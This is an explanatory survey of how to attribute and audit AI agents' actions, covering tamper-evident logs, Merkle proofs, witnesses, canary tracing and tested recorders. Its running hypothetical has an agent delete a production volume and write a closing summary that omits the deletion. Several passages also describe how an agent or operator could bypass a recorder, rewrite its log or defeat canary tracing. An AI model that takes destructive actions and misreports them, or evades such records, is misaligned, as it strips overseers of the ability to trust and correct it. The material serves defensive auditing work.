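A provenance graph is weak evidence if a suspect can alter it afterwards. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) is mainly about researchers who fake their results, but it also defines a property that records of agents' actions should have.

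The definition starts with a designation $D$, a rule that selects which actions the record must cover, such as tool calls and file writes. For every executed action $x_k$ that $D$ selects, the record must contain an entry $e_k$ that binds together:

- the identity $\alpha_k$ of the agent that performed the action;
- its content $(\iota_k, \omega_k)$, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
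- its position in the order of the session.

After the session, no party, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that a selected action must have no way to take effect before its entry exists. Telling an agent to keep its own log doesn't meet this requirement, because a fault or a dishonest operator could make it skip an entry. They don't prescribe a mechanism, but their own version uses an append-only log signed by an outside server.

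**Identity.** The entry identifies which AI agent acted, even when one agent started others. It doesn't cover actions by people, so if the engineer typed the deletion command in a second terminal, the agent's record could be complete and unaltered without mentioning the deletion. The definition also doesn't require the entry to identify the person for whom the agent acted, although the delegated token does identify that person.

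The entry preserves the action's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily the reason for it. The engineer's instruction is not an action by the agent, so a record could satisfy the definition without containing the instruction, and the engineer could still hide it. A recorder that also covered users' prompts would prevent this. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the inputs and outputs were true. If a tool wrongly reported the production volume as unused, the record would preserve the error.

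Content and completeness are also hard to reconcile, because the entry must exist before the action takes effect, but a deletion has no output until afterwards. A recorder would presumably need one entry for the request and another for the result. If the machine crashed between the two, the record would prove that the agent had requested the deletion but not that it happened, and the investigator would have to consult the target's log.

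An action's position in the session record shows its order but not the time it happened. The record can prove that a deletion was the agent's ninth action, but linking that action to the storage service's log entry for 02:14 requires reliable clocks or an identifier that appears in both records. When several agents work in parallel, some of their actions have no defined order.

The conclusion also depends on the choice of $D$. Suppose the agent writes a deletion script at 01:50 and schedules it to run at 02:14. A record of tool calls will include the scheduling but not the deletion, which happens outside the harness. An investigator who searches the record only for a deletion at 02:14 would wrongly clear the agent.

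### Tracing an agent from outside

An outside victim has none of these records. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to trace an agent's visible behaviour to the account that pays for its model. An authority, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, in material the agent is about to read. The authority then asks the model's vendor to search its logs from a narrow period for the canary. The vendor returns a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts.

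The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as an invented reference number in a reply to a customer-service agent. In the paper's tests, an exact search could recover every such string that reached the model. The agent's software removed some strings before that point by summarising a page or stripping out its hidden parts, so visible text worked better than hidden fields.

An operator who wants to avoid detection can rewrite incoming text and destroy any exact string, so for these cases the paper uses properties of meaning or style, such as the caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Each property is common by itself, so the authority secretly picks several from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The table shows results for five properties, of which the vendor had to find three in conversations and four in the other settings.

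| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after the operator rewrote every property on the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewriting made most of the searches fail in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. But it can also remove information from the operator's messages. In a separate test with nine properties per conversation, it removed over a quarter of the names and numbers, and the vendor still found 84.7% of the marked sessions.

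The last column matters more for attribution. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The detector is accurate enough to give investigators a shortlist, but not nearly accurate enough to justify suspending an account automatically. The figures for web pages and hacking exercises may also overstate its accuracy, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and so gave it more material to analyse.

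The method can't trace agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. It requires an honest vendor that keeps logs, and the agent must still be reading new material. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left no time to plant anything for the agent to read. Even a successful trace identifies only an account, which may belong to someone whose key was stolen.

Part of the idea could still help with the 02:14 incident. Under the paper's definition, any sufficiently long string is a marker if it is unique in the period searched, and the production volume's identifier would probably qualify. The company could ask the model's vendor to search the logs for the company's account from shortly before 02:14 for that identifier. A tool call containing it would be good evidence that the agent requested the deletion, because neither the engineer nor the second administrator could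 edit those logs. Finding no such call would be weaker evidence that the agent did not request it, because a command can select a volume without including its identifier.

### Stolen and borrowed keys

Most of these methods assume that whoever uses a credential is the party it identifies. Jones and colleagues explain that the holder of a bearer token, a common type of credential, can use it without further proof of eligibility. Suppose the second administrator logs in to the workstation at 02:13, copies session 7's delegated token and sends the deletion. The storage service checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions, which are all valid because the token is genuine. Its log entry records session 7 acting for the engineer, and the provenance graph in the right-hand column of the 02:14 table is false even though it is correctly formed.

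In this case, delegation makes investigators more likely to believe a wrong attribution. An investigator who knows that people and agents share the engineer's token has reason to doubt the name in the log, but a token made specifically for session 7 looks like proof of who acted.

If the engineer's own token and the agent's actor token are both on the workstation, the engineer could send them to the authorisation server and receive a new token that identifies the agent as the actor, without copying the existing delegated token. The server can require the requesting program to authenticate itself first, but that helps little if the program's password is on the same machine.

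Some designs make copying harder. The token in one of the RFC's examples expires after a minute. Other tokens work only with a private key, although Surapani and colleagues note that possession of the key doesn't prove that the model chose the action for an authorised purpose. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for communication between agents in which a protected component, the kernel, holds the private key and signs on the agent's behalf. The paper concludes that, unless someone has compromised the kernel, a valid signature shows that the named agent performed the recorded action. This seems too strong, because a person who controls the agent's program may be able to submit a command for the kernel to sign as though the model had requested it, without seeing the key.

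*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes the general problem as "The witness is also the suspect". Someone who controls the software that writes the records can produce false ones that pass every signature check. Its approach is to examine evidence about the machine's state together with the record of the action.

Keita and Homan move the signing key to an outside service that the user can't access. For records of experiments, they express the resulting protection as a bound:

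$$\Pr[\mathrm{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \text{ and } R^* \neq R] \leq \varepsilon_{\mathrm{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{hash}}$$

Here $R$ is the record of what the monitoring software observed, $R^*$ is a record that a cheat submits in its place, and $\sigma^*$ is the signature submitted with $R^*$. The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash, and both are practically zero. A cheat therefore has almost no chance of passing off a different record as the one the software made.

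The bound doesn't cover the case where $R$ was false from the start. The outside service receives only a hash, so it would also sign the hash of a false record. Keita and Homan acknowledge that their software can't prevent a tampered operating system from feeding it false information, and that anyone who stole the service's key could produce valid signatures for anything.

Even so, a stolen token can leave a mismatch between logs. The storage service's log attributes the second administrator's command to session 7, but the session's record has no entry for it because the command never passed through the recorder. If the record is otherwise complete, either someone used the token outside the session or the agent found a way around the recorder. To remove the mismatch, the administrator would have to insert a fake tool call into the harness. The session's record would then match the storage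 service's log, but the model vendor's log would contain no response with that command. The administrator could avoid this second mismatch by typing an instruction into the session that made the model write the command.

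## What append-only logs can and cannot prove

Comparing two logs can expose a copied token only if nobody has rewritten either log first. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and their usual answer is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but cannot be changed or shortened without detection. Such a log is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because someone with enough access can still destroy it, though an investigator who runs the right check will notice.

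### Hash chains

Suppose agent session 7 did delete the production volume at 02:14, and its record has eight entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| $e_0$ | The engineer's instruction to clear out unused volumes |
| $e_1$ | Tool call: list the volumes |
| $e_2$ | Result: the list |
| $e_3$ | Tool call: check when each volume was last in use |
| $e_4$ | Result: dates that wrongly show the production volume as unused |
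| $e_5$ | Tool call: delete the production volume |
| $e_6$ | Result: deletion confirmed |
| $e_7$ | The agent's closing summary, which omits the deletion |

The simplest protection is a hash chain. For each entry, the recorder joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the result:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

$H$ is the hash function, and $\parallel$ joins two strings end to end. Entry 0 has no predecessor, so the recorder uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point, so $h_7$ is a fingerprint of the whole record.

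Now suppose the engineer changes the instruction in $e_0$ to something harmless. The stored $h_0$ no longer matches the entry, and anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch. The engineer can correct $h_0$, but then $h_1$ is wrong, because the recorder calculated it from the old $h_0$. Correcting $h_1$ breaks $h_2$, and so on up to $h_7$.

However, the engineer can correct all eight hashes, because the calculation involves no secret. An ordinary laptop can redo a million short entries in about a second. The false record then has a valid chain. The second administrator and the agent could do the same if they can write to the file. Only a copy of the old $h_7$, kept where they can't reach it, would expose them. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, that copy is only 32 bytes, so an investigator could keep it on paper.

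A hash chain proves little without some control over who can rewrite it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the integrity of records on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. But if a suspect can rewrite the hash chain, an append-only store without hashes on someone else's server is better evidence.

### Keys that the machine erases

In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property called forward integrity: an intruder who takes over a machine cannot secretly change the log entries from before the break-in. A year later Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a full design. The machine that keeps the log shares a secret key, $A_0$, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry $e_j$, the logging machine then takes three steps:

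1. It extends the hash chain to get $h_j$.
2. It uses the current key, $A_j$, to calculate a tag for $h_j$, called a message authentication code. Only someone with the key can produce the right tag.
3. It calculates the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases $A_j$.

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so a later key doesn't reveal an earlier one. Suppose the second administrator breaks into the workstation just after the recorder has finished with $e_5$, the deletion, and finds $A_6$ in memory. The administrator can now write anything as $e_6$. But a changed $e_5$ would need a new tag made with $A_5$, which the workstation no longer has. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can compute every key in turn and check every tag.

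Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from $A_j$, so an intruder can't read the old entries. The trusted machine can also give a reviewer the keys to some entries but not others. This would suit agents' transcripts, which may contain passwords or customer data.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a break-in, the intruder can make the machine log anything, and that cryptography can reveal that entries were deleted but can't prevent the deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a writable CD or a printer. They also say that the scheme is unnecessary if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can then send each entry away immediately. Most cloud servers have such a connection, so forward integrity matters mainly for laptops, isolated machines and periods when the network is down.

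A more serious problem in a dispute between colleagues is that the design assumes the logging machine is honest at the start. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey says such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". An engineer who administers their own workstation could copy $A_0$ before the first entry and rewrite the record at any time. Whoever runs the trusted machine could do the same, because that machine also holds $A_0$. Kelsey mentions that Jason Holt later adapted the idea to digital signatures, which people can check without being able to forge. Signatures prevent rewriting by whoever runs the trusted machine, but not by the engineer.

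### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest from the first entry. They had in mind insiders with enough access to subvert the logging system. Their design requires the operator to keep proving to outside auditors that the log is intact, and at least one of those auditors must be honest.

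With a hash chain, such proofs are long. To show that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million, the operator might have to send 800 MB of data, whereas Crosby and Wallach's prototype needs 3 KB. It uses a Merkle tree, a structure that Ralph Merkle introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1979. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash remains. This last hash is the root. For session 7, the tree looks like this:

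```
                       root
                 /              \
           h0123                  h4567
          /     \                /     \
       h01       h23          h45       h67
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
     |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
     e0   e1   e2   e3      e4   e5   e6   e7
```

Here $h_5$ is the hash of $e_5$ alone, unlike in the chain.

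*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) specifies the best-known logs of this kind, the public logs of website certificates. Browsers use certificates to recognise genuine websites, and the logs let a site's owner notice a certificate issued without permission. The same structure works for any kind of data. At intervals, the operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to every entry in the tree.

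Suppose a court has a signed tree head for all eight entries, and the company wants to show the court $e_5$ without disclosing the rest. It sends $e_5$ with an inclusion proof of three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. The court's expert can then recalculate the root:

1. Hash $e_5$ to get $h_5$.
2. Hash $h_4$ and $h_5$ together to get $h_{45}$.
3. Hash $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$ together to get $h_{4567}$.
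4. Hash $h_{0123}$ and $h_{4567}$ together, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the company has altered $e_5$, the first step gives a different hash. The company would then have to find other hashes that still lead to the signed root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Certificate logs also put a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

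Doubling the log's length adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, which take up $20 \times 32 = 640$ bytes with SHA-256.

An inclusion proof can show that the record contains a deletion, but it can't show that the record contains none. To check that the record contains no deletion by session 7, an investigator could obtain all the entries and confirm that they reproduce the signed root. Crosby and Wallach offer a shorter method, in which each node of the tree carries a summary of the entries below it, such as whether any is a deletion, and the hashes cover these summaries too. The operator can then return every deletion and prove that none is missing, as long as the recorder labelled the entries correctly.

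The same method lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This could settle some cases where a transcript is missing and nobody knows whether it expired or someone destroyed it.

### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log. A consistency proof shows that a later version extends an earlier one without changing it.

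Suppose an auditor saved the signed tree head when the log had six entries, just after the tool call for the deletion, and later receives the one for eight entries. Leaving out the extra bytes, the two roots are:

$$\mathrm{root}_6 = H(h_{0123} \parallel h_{45})$$

$$\mathrm{root}_8 = H(h_{0123} \parallel H(h_{45} \parallel h_{67}))$$

The operator sends $h_{0123}$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$. The auditor calculates the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the engineer had edited $e_0$ in between, $h_{0123}$ would have changed, and no single value of $h_{0123}$ could produce both roots.

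The auditor never sees the entries, so the company can keep its commands private. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes. With a hash chain, the auditor would have to go through every entry the operator had added since the earlier version.

These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular tree head can tamper with the entries it covers. In their design, whoever submits an entry must therefore pass the new tree head to auditors immediately. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since even in 2009 their prototype could add 1,750 entries per second on a single processor core.

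### Split views and outside witnesses

A dishonest operator can also show different logs to different readers, which is called a split view. Suppose the company runs the log itself and makes two copies after $e_4$. The copy it shows its insurer records that the engineer typed the deletion command, while the copy it shows the agent's vendor records that session 7 issued it. Each copy has its own signed tree heads, and every inclusion and consistency proof within it is valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view can defeat their checks, and that readers therefore have to trust each log's operator.

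*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains why a split view is hard to keep up. Once the insurer has accepted a tree head from one copy, it will reject any later tree head that doesn't extend it, so the company must show the insurer that copy forever. If the insurer and the vendor ever compare tree heads for the same number of entries, they will find two different roots, both signed by the company. The company's only excuse would be that an intruder had taken over its system. If the tree heads cover different numbers of entries, the insurer and the vendor can ask for a consistency proof, which the company won't be able to produce.

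But an insurer and a vendor may never talk to each other, so some logs use witnesses, which are outside parties that remember the last tree head they accepted from each log. When the operator sends a new tree head, a witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any tree head that too few witnesses have signed. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but guarding against split views takes a quorum of $N$ out of $M$ witnesses.

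A larger quorum makes it harder for the company to get both copies signed, because any two groups of $N$ witnesses out of $M$ share at least $2N - M$ members, and every shared member would have to break the rules by signing both. With a quorum of three out of five, at least one witness would have to be dishonest, and with four out of five, at least three would. With two out of five, the groups need not overlap, so the company could get each copy signed by a different pair of honest witnesses.

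Witnesses also need to be independent of one another. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 dedicated witness devices, but a single organisation, TrustFabric, backs the whole network. For a reader who doubts TrustFabric, 15 signatures may provide little more assurance than one.

A company could use witnesses without publishing its log. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, describes a log whose entries stay on the company's own machines. The company sends out only signed tree heads, called checkpoints. It must name its witnesses, and witnesses it runs itself don't count. It must also declare a maximum time between checkpoints, so that witnesses notice if one is missing. A thief with the company's signing key could forge new checkpoints but not replace those that witnesses already hold.

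*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in June 2026, describes an existing framework for signed statements that the proposal can use to register its checkpoints. But a registry that only accepts and dates each checkpoint shows only that the checkpoint existed by that date. To rule out a rewritten history, the registry has to check each new checkpoint against the last one it accepted.

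### What a valid proof establishes

Crosby and Wallach call the guarantee historical consistency and define it roughly as follows. Suppose a valid consistency proof connects $C_m$ and $C_n$, the signed tree heads for the first $m$ and $n$ entries, with $m \leq n$. If one inclusion proof shows that entry $X$ is at a position under $C_m$, and another shows that entry $X'$ is at the same position under $C_n$, then $X = X'$.

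An investigator can rely on an entry being unchanged since the operator committed to it if an independent party kept the earlier tree head and the hash function is still secure. Hash functions can become insecure over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash. To keep an old log useful as evidence, its operator should commit to it again with a newer hash function before the old one fails.

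This guarantee rules out some deceptions by the engineer and the agent. If a witness signed a tree head for session 7's record at 03:00, the engineer can't secretly remove the instruction in $e_0$ at nine the next morning. The agent can't secretly remove its tool call from the committed record either, even with full access to the workstation.

When a hash check fails, the investigator learns that someone changed the record, and can find the altered entry if the old hashes survive. The check doesn't show who made the change or what the entry originally contained. Recovering the original requires a copy, so a company that wants to settle disputes needs backups of its logs as well as hashes.

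### False, missing and late entries

An append-only log's guarantee begins only when the operator commits to an entry, and it doesn't cover whether the entry is true. The table shows how the four failures described at the start can therefore still occur: framing, false self-reports, blame for the owner of a shared credential, and honest confusion.

| Limit | Example from the 02:14 incident | Failures left open |
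|---|---|---|
| Entries that were false from the start | The engineer feeds the recorder a tool call that the model never made | Framing, false self-reports and blame for a credential's owner |
| Events that nobody logged | The second administrator types the command in another terminal | All four |
| Changes before commitment | Someone edits the record at 02:20, and the next checkpoint is at 03:00 | Framing, and false self-reports if the agent can edit its record |
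| A cut-off tail | The record ends at $e_4$, just before the deletion | All four |
| Wrong clocks | The workstation's clock runs three minutes slow | Honest confusion, and framing if someone set the clock wrong on purpose |

**False entries.** Mih warns that if a company logs false records, witnessing them only produces "a perfectly witnessed set of false records", and forbids companies to present a witness's signature as evidence that an entry is accurate. Witnesses, like Keita and Homan's signing service, see only hashes. In session 7's record, a valid proof for $e_7$ shows that the agent's summary omitted the deletion from the start, but doesn't make the summary true. If the storage service recorded only the engineer's name, hashing its log would preserve that ambiguous entry. The remedy is to compare the record with one from a different source, such as the model vendor's log.

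Missing events are harder to deal with, because a log can be intact but incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for recording agents' actions, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Mih's log can prove that nothing is missing between two committed entries, but not that the company logged everything or kept only one log. If an administrator switches logging off before acting, no hash breaks, so checking the hashes won't reveal the gap.

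An event missing from the log can harm any of the suspects. If session 7's record contains no deletion, the engineer can still claim that the agent got around the recorder. If the agent really did so while using the engineer's token, the storage service will log the deletion under the engineer's identity, and the session record will have no tool call showing that the agent did it. It would help to record every command on the workstation, including those from other terminals, as long as the suspects can't turn that recorder off.

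**Changes before commitment.** With hourly checkpoints at 02:00 and 03:00, a person who can write to the record has about 46 minutes after the deletion to alter the record. Mih puts the longest possible window at the declared interval plus the witness's delay. Shorter intervals narrow the window, and because each checkpoint is small, they add little overhead. Some delay usually remains, though. Several widely used system loggers queue events before writing them to disk, and a fast enough intruder can alter an event in the queue before anything protects it.

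Erasing keys and using outside witnesses complement each other. A witness catches later changes to entries under a checkpoint, even by someone who controlled the machine from the beginning. Erasing keys also protects entries between checkpoints, but only against someone who takes control after the recorder has written them. If the second administrator gained access at 02:20, erased keys would still protect the 02:14 entry against that administrator, but not against an engineer who had copied the first key that morning.

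If someone removes $e_5$, $e_6$ and $e_7$ from the end of a hash chain before anyone else has seen any of their hashes, the log still passes every check, because the first five entries form a valid chain on their own. This is a problem because the last entries before an outage are often the ones in dispute.

Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by having the machine write a closing record and then erase its last key. If an intruder cuts the log after $e_4$, they can't add a valid closing record there, because the machine has already erased $A_5$. The machine also notifies the trusted machine when it starts each log, so nobody can delete the whole file and claim that it never existed. But a crash can also leave a log without a closing record, so an investigator who finds none would know that the log may be incomplete, but not whether somebody had cut it. A missed checkpoint is equally ambiguous,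 but it alerts the witnesses while other evidence may still be fresh.

An append-only log preserves the order in which entries arrived, but their timestamps come from the machine's clock. A witnessed tree head shows that an entry existed by a certain time. To show that the entry isn't older than its timestamp, the log needs to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as another machine's latest hash. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's hashes, although their aim is to make old entries harder to rewrite. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes a way to prove the order of events across services that don't trust one another.

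Suppose session 7's recorder and the storage service exchanged hashes at 02:10 and 02:15 by the service's clock. The tool call is stamped 02:11 because the workstation's clock was slow, but its position between the two exchanges shows that it happened in the same five minutes as the deletion. The exchanges can't show whether the call or the deletion came first. More frequent exchanges would narrow the interval, but a tool call and the deletion it caused may be less than a second apart, so matching them still requires an identifier that appears in both logs.

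## Tests of recorders built for AI agents

An append-only log preserves whatever entries it receives, so its value as evidence depends on the recorder, the program that turns an agent's actions into those entries. A recorder can run inside the agent's process, at a gateway that forwards the agent's tool calls, or in the operating system or cloud service that carries out the resulting commands.

Researchers have tested only some of the recorders they have designed. Nian et al. and Bindschaedler et al. measured working recorders. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian built a small proof-of-concept library for *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), but did not test it against attacks or measure its speed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) only describes an architecture.

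### What existing agent software records

Nian and colleagues set five criteria for an audit. The record must show what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, and who was responsible, and it must be trustworthy. None of the 11 earlier works they rated met all five, and only two offered any protection against tampering. They rate their own framework as meeting all five, but acknowledge that the recorder they tested is better at recording who executed an action than at recording the chain of people and agents behind it.

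They also ran a security scanner on six open-source agent projects. It produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical, and nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the projects' logs.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. The other 13 lack even that. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

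### Inside the agent's process

The simplest approach is to add callbacks to the agent's program. These are functions that run whenever a particular event happens and write a log entry. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, this kind of recording gives direct access to information specific to the agent. That can include prompts and plans that never leave the process.

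Ojewale and colleagues' library uses callbacks to log a model's training, and a similar component to log requests to the finished model. Staff can add approvals and exceptions, with reasons, through a command-line tool. These records all go into one hash-chained file. Signatures are optional, so by default anyone who can write to the file could change it and recalculate the chain. Replaying the chain would reveal that the log had been truncated only if someone else had kept a hash from the removed entries, though Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it confirms that nobody has truncated the log.

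The library tracks a model from training to deployment but doesn't record individual tool calls. After the 02:14 incident, it might show who approved the agent for production systems. That would help decide whom to hold responsible for the deletion, but it wouldn't show who issued the command.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain detects false records that the harness writes as it runs. They added a chain to a coding agent called aider. In 14 runs they made the harness leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

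An unmodified harness can also leave events out of its records. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

Anyone who can modify the agent's program can falsify a record made inside it. On the engineer's workstation, that includes the engineer, the second administrator and possibly the agent.

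### At a gateway

A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call before it takes effect. Nian and colleagues tested one called Aegis, which allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval. Aegis then records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed hash chain. Whoever runs the gateway presumably holds the signing key.

Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and 1% of calls took more than 23.1 milliseconds. That is negligible for an agent whose model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. The attacks in the test were attempts to misuse tools. Nian and colleagues report no attempts to alter the log, and they base their confidence in the log on its cryptography.

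Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their log by attacking it. Their Agent Flight Recorder intercepts tool calls and records what the agent proposed, which checks and approvals the proposal received, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had read, the agent's software versions and which agent, if any, delegated the task. It groups entries into batches of 100 and sends one hash per batch to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The operator's key signs the blockchain transactions.

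The tests covered editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, as well as creating split views, or forks. The table shows the share of attacks that each level of protection detected.

| Protection | Edits | Deletions | Reordering | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured entries only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
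| The same, with hashes on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The simulated attacker did not change the other hashes, but an engineer who controlled the log could recalculate both the chain and the trees. In a dispute with that engineer, only the last row would offer much protection.

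The structured entries also made searches more precise. In a simulated attack with planted instructions, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the labelled fields returned only the relevant entry. This advantage comes from the labels, so a company could get it without cryptography.

Dai and colleagues instead had a second program write its own record. Their test environment kept a ledger of messages between the harness and the model, and of the processes the agent started. They compared the ledger with the harness's record to find entries missing from either one. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. In a test on other records without the ledger, one AI reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones, while human readers, by majority verdict, flagged 37%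 and 10%.

This is the best experimental support for comparing records from independent sources. It doesn't show that a second record helps when the same suspect controls both.

*PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, also distinguishes records by who wrote them. It treats a claim such as "the tests passed" as proven only if a gateway wrote the supporting record, because an agent with its own signing key could attach a valid signature to a false result.

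A gateway misses commands that bypass it, such as one typed in a second terminal. The company could close this gap by giving the gateway the only credential that can delete volumes. Even then, the gateway's operator could falsify its log, and a person might be able to submit a command that looked like the agent's.

### In the operating system or the cloud service

A program opens files, starts other programs and uses the network through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's core, the kernel. A recorder that logs system calls can capture commands from every terminal on the machine, and which program started each one. In the 02:14 incident, it could often distinguish a command that the harness started from one that someone typed in an ordinary shell.

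System calls alone give little evidence of why an agent acted, so *AgentSight* (2025) also captures the agent's encrypted traffic. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, used the same facility to build a recorder called Nitro. Nitro computes a cryptographic tag for each event inside the kernel, before the event enters a queue where an intruder could alter it. It then replaces the key, much as in Schneier and Kelsey's design.

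Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro with two attacks from earlier research. In one, an intruder takes over the machine and removes the evidence, and the other involves a backdoor in the Firefox browser. They repeated the attacks 20 times, and Nitro detected the tampering and identified the unaltered entries every time. Under heavy load, an earlier tamper-evident logger, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. Such losses matter for attribution because an overloaded logger can leave the same kind of gap as a suspect who deletes entries.

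Like Schneier and Kelsey's design, Nitro offers little protection against an engineer who administers the workstation from the start. That engineer could also switch the recorder off.

A cloud service is harder for a suspect to reach, and it records every request it receives, including those made from other machines with stolen tokens. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the receiving service signs a receipt for each action with its own key, so neither the agent nor its operator can forge one. If someone steals that key, only receipts logged between the theft and the key's revocation are in doubt. But when the engineer and the agent share a token, a receipt, like an ordinary log entry, doesn't show which of them acted. An investigator would want both the service's record, to establish what happened, and the operating system's record, to establish which program sent the request.

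| Recorder | Where it captures events | Who holds the key | Attacks on the record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues' library | Inside the process | No key by default | None | Not measured |
| Aegis | Gateway | Presumably the gateway's operator | None reported | 8.3 ms per call |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Interception of tool calls | The operator | Edits, deletions, reordering and forks | 0.048 ms and 512 bytes per entry, against 272 bytes for a plain log |
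| Dai and colleagues' ledger | Outside the harness | Relies on separate storage | Omissions, rewrites and fabrications | Not a focus of the tests |
| Nitro | Kernel | The kernel, with the starting secret also held by the auditor | Truncation and other tampering | About 65 MB of kernel memory and 345 MB of ordinary memory |
| Brömme's black box | Not fixed | Left to the implementer | None | Not measured |

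The times for Aegis and the Flight Recorder are both medians, but they aren't directly comparable because the Aegis time includes a network round trip and safety checks. The Flight Recorder's time comes from a synthetic workload on a single machine. One entry in a hundred took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because completing a batch requires preparing a blockchain transaction.

### Remote attestation

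A signature cannot show whether someone has modified the recorder that requested it. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed receipts of permission decisions, acknowledges that a receipt alone cannot prove that the host machine was trustworthy. Remote attestation partly addresses this problem by providing hardware-backed evidence of which software was running.

It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates even from the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the procedure:

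1. The TEE loads a program and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. When someone requests proof, the hardware's attestation service signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the program's input and output.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate of the chip maker or cloud provider, and compares the measurement with that of the published program.

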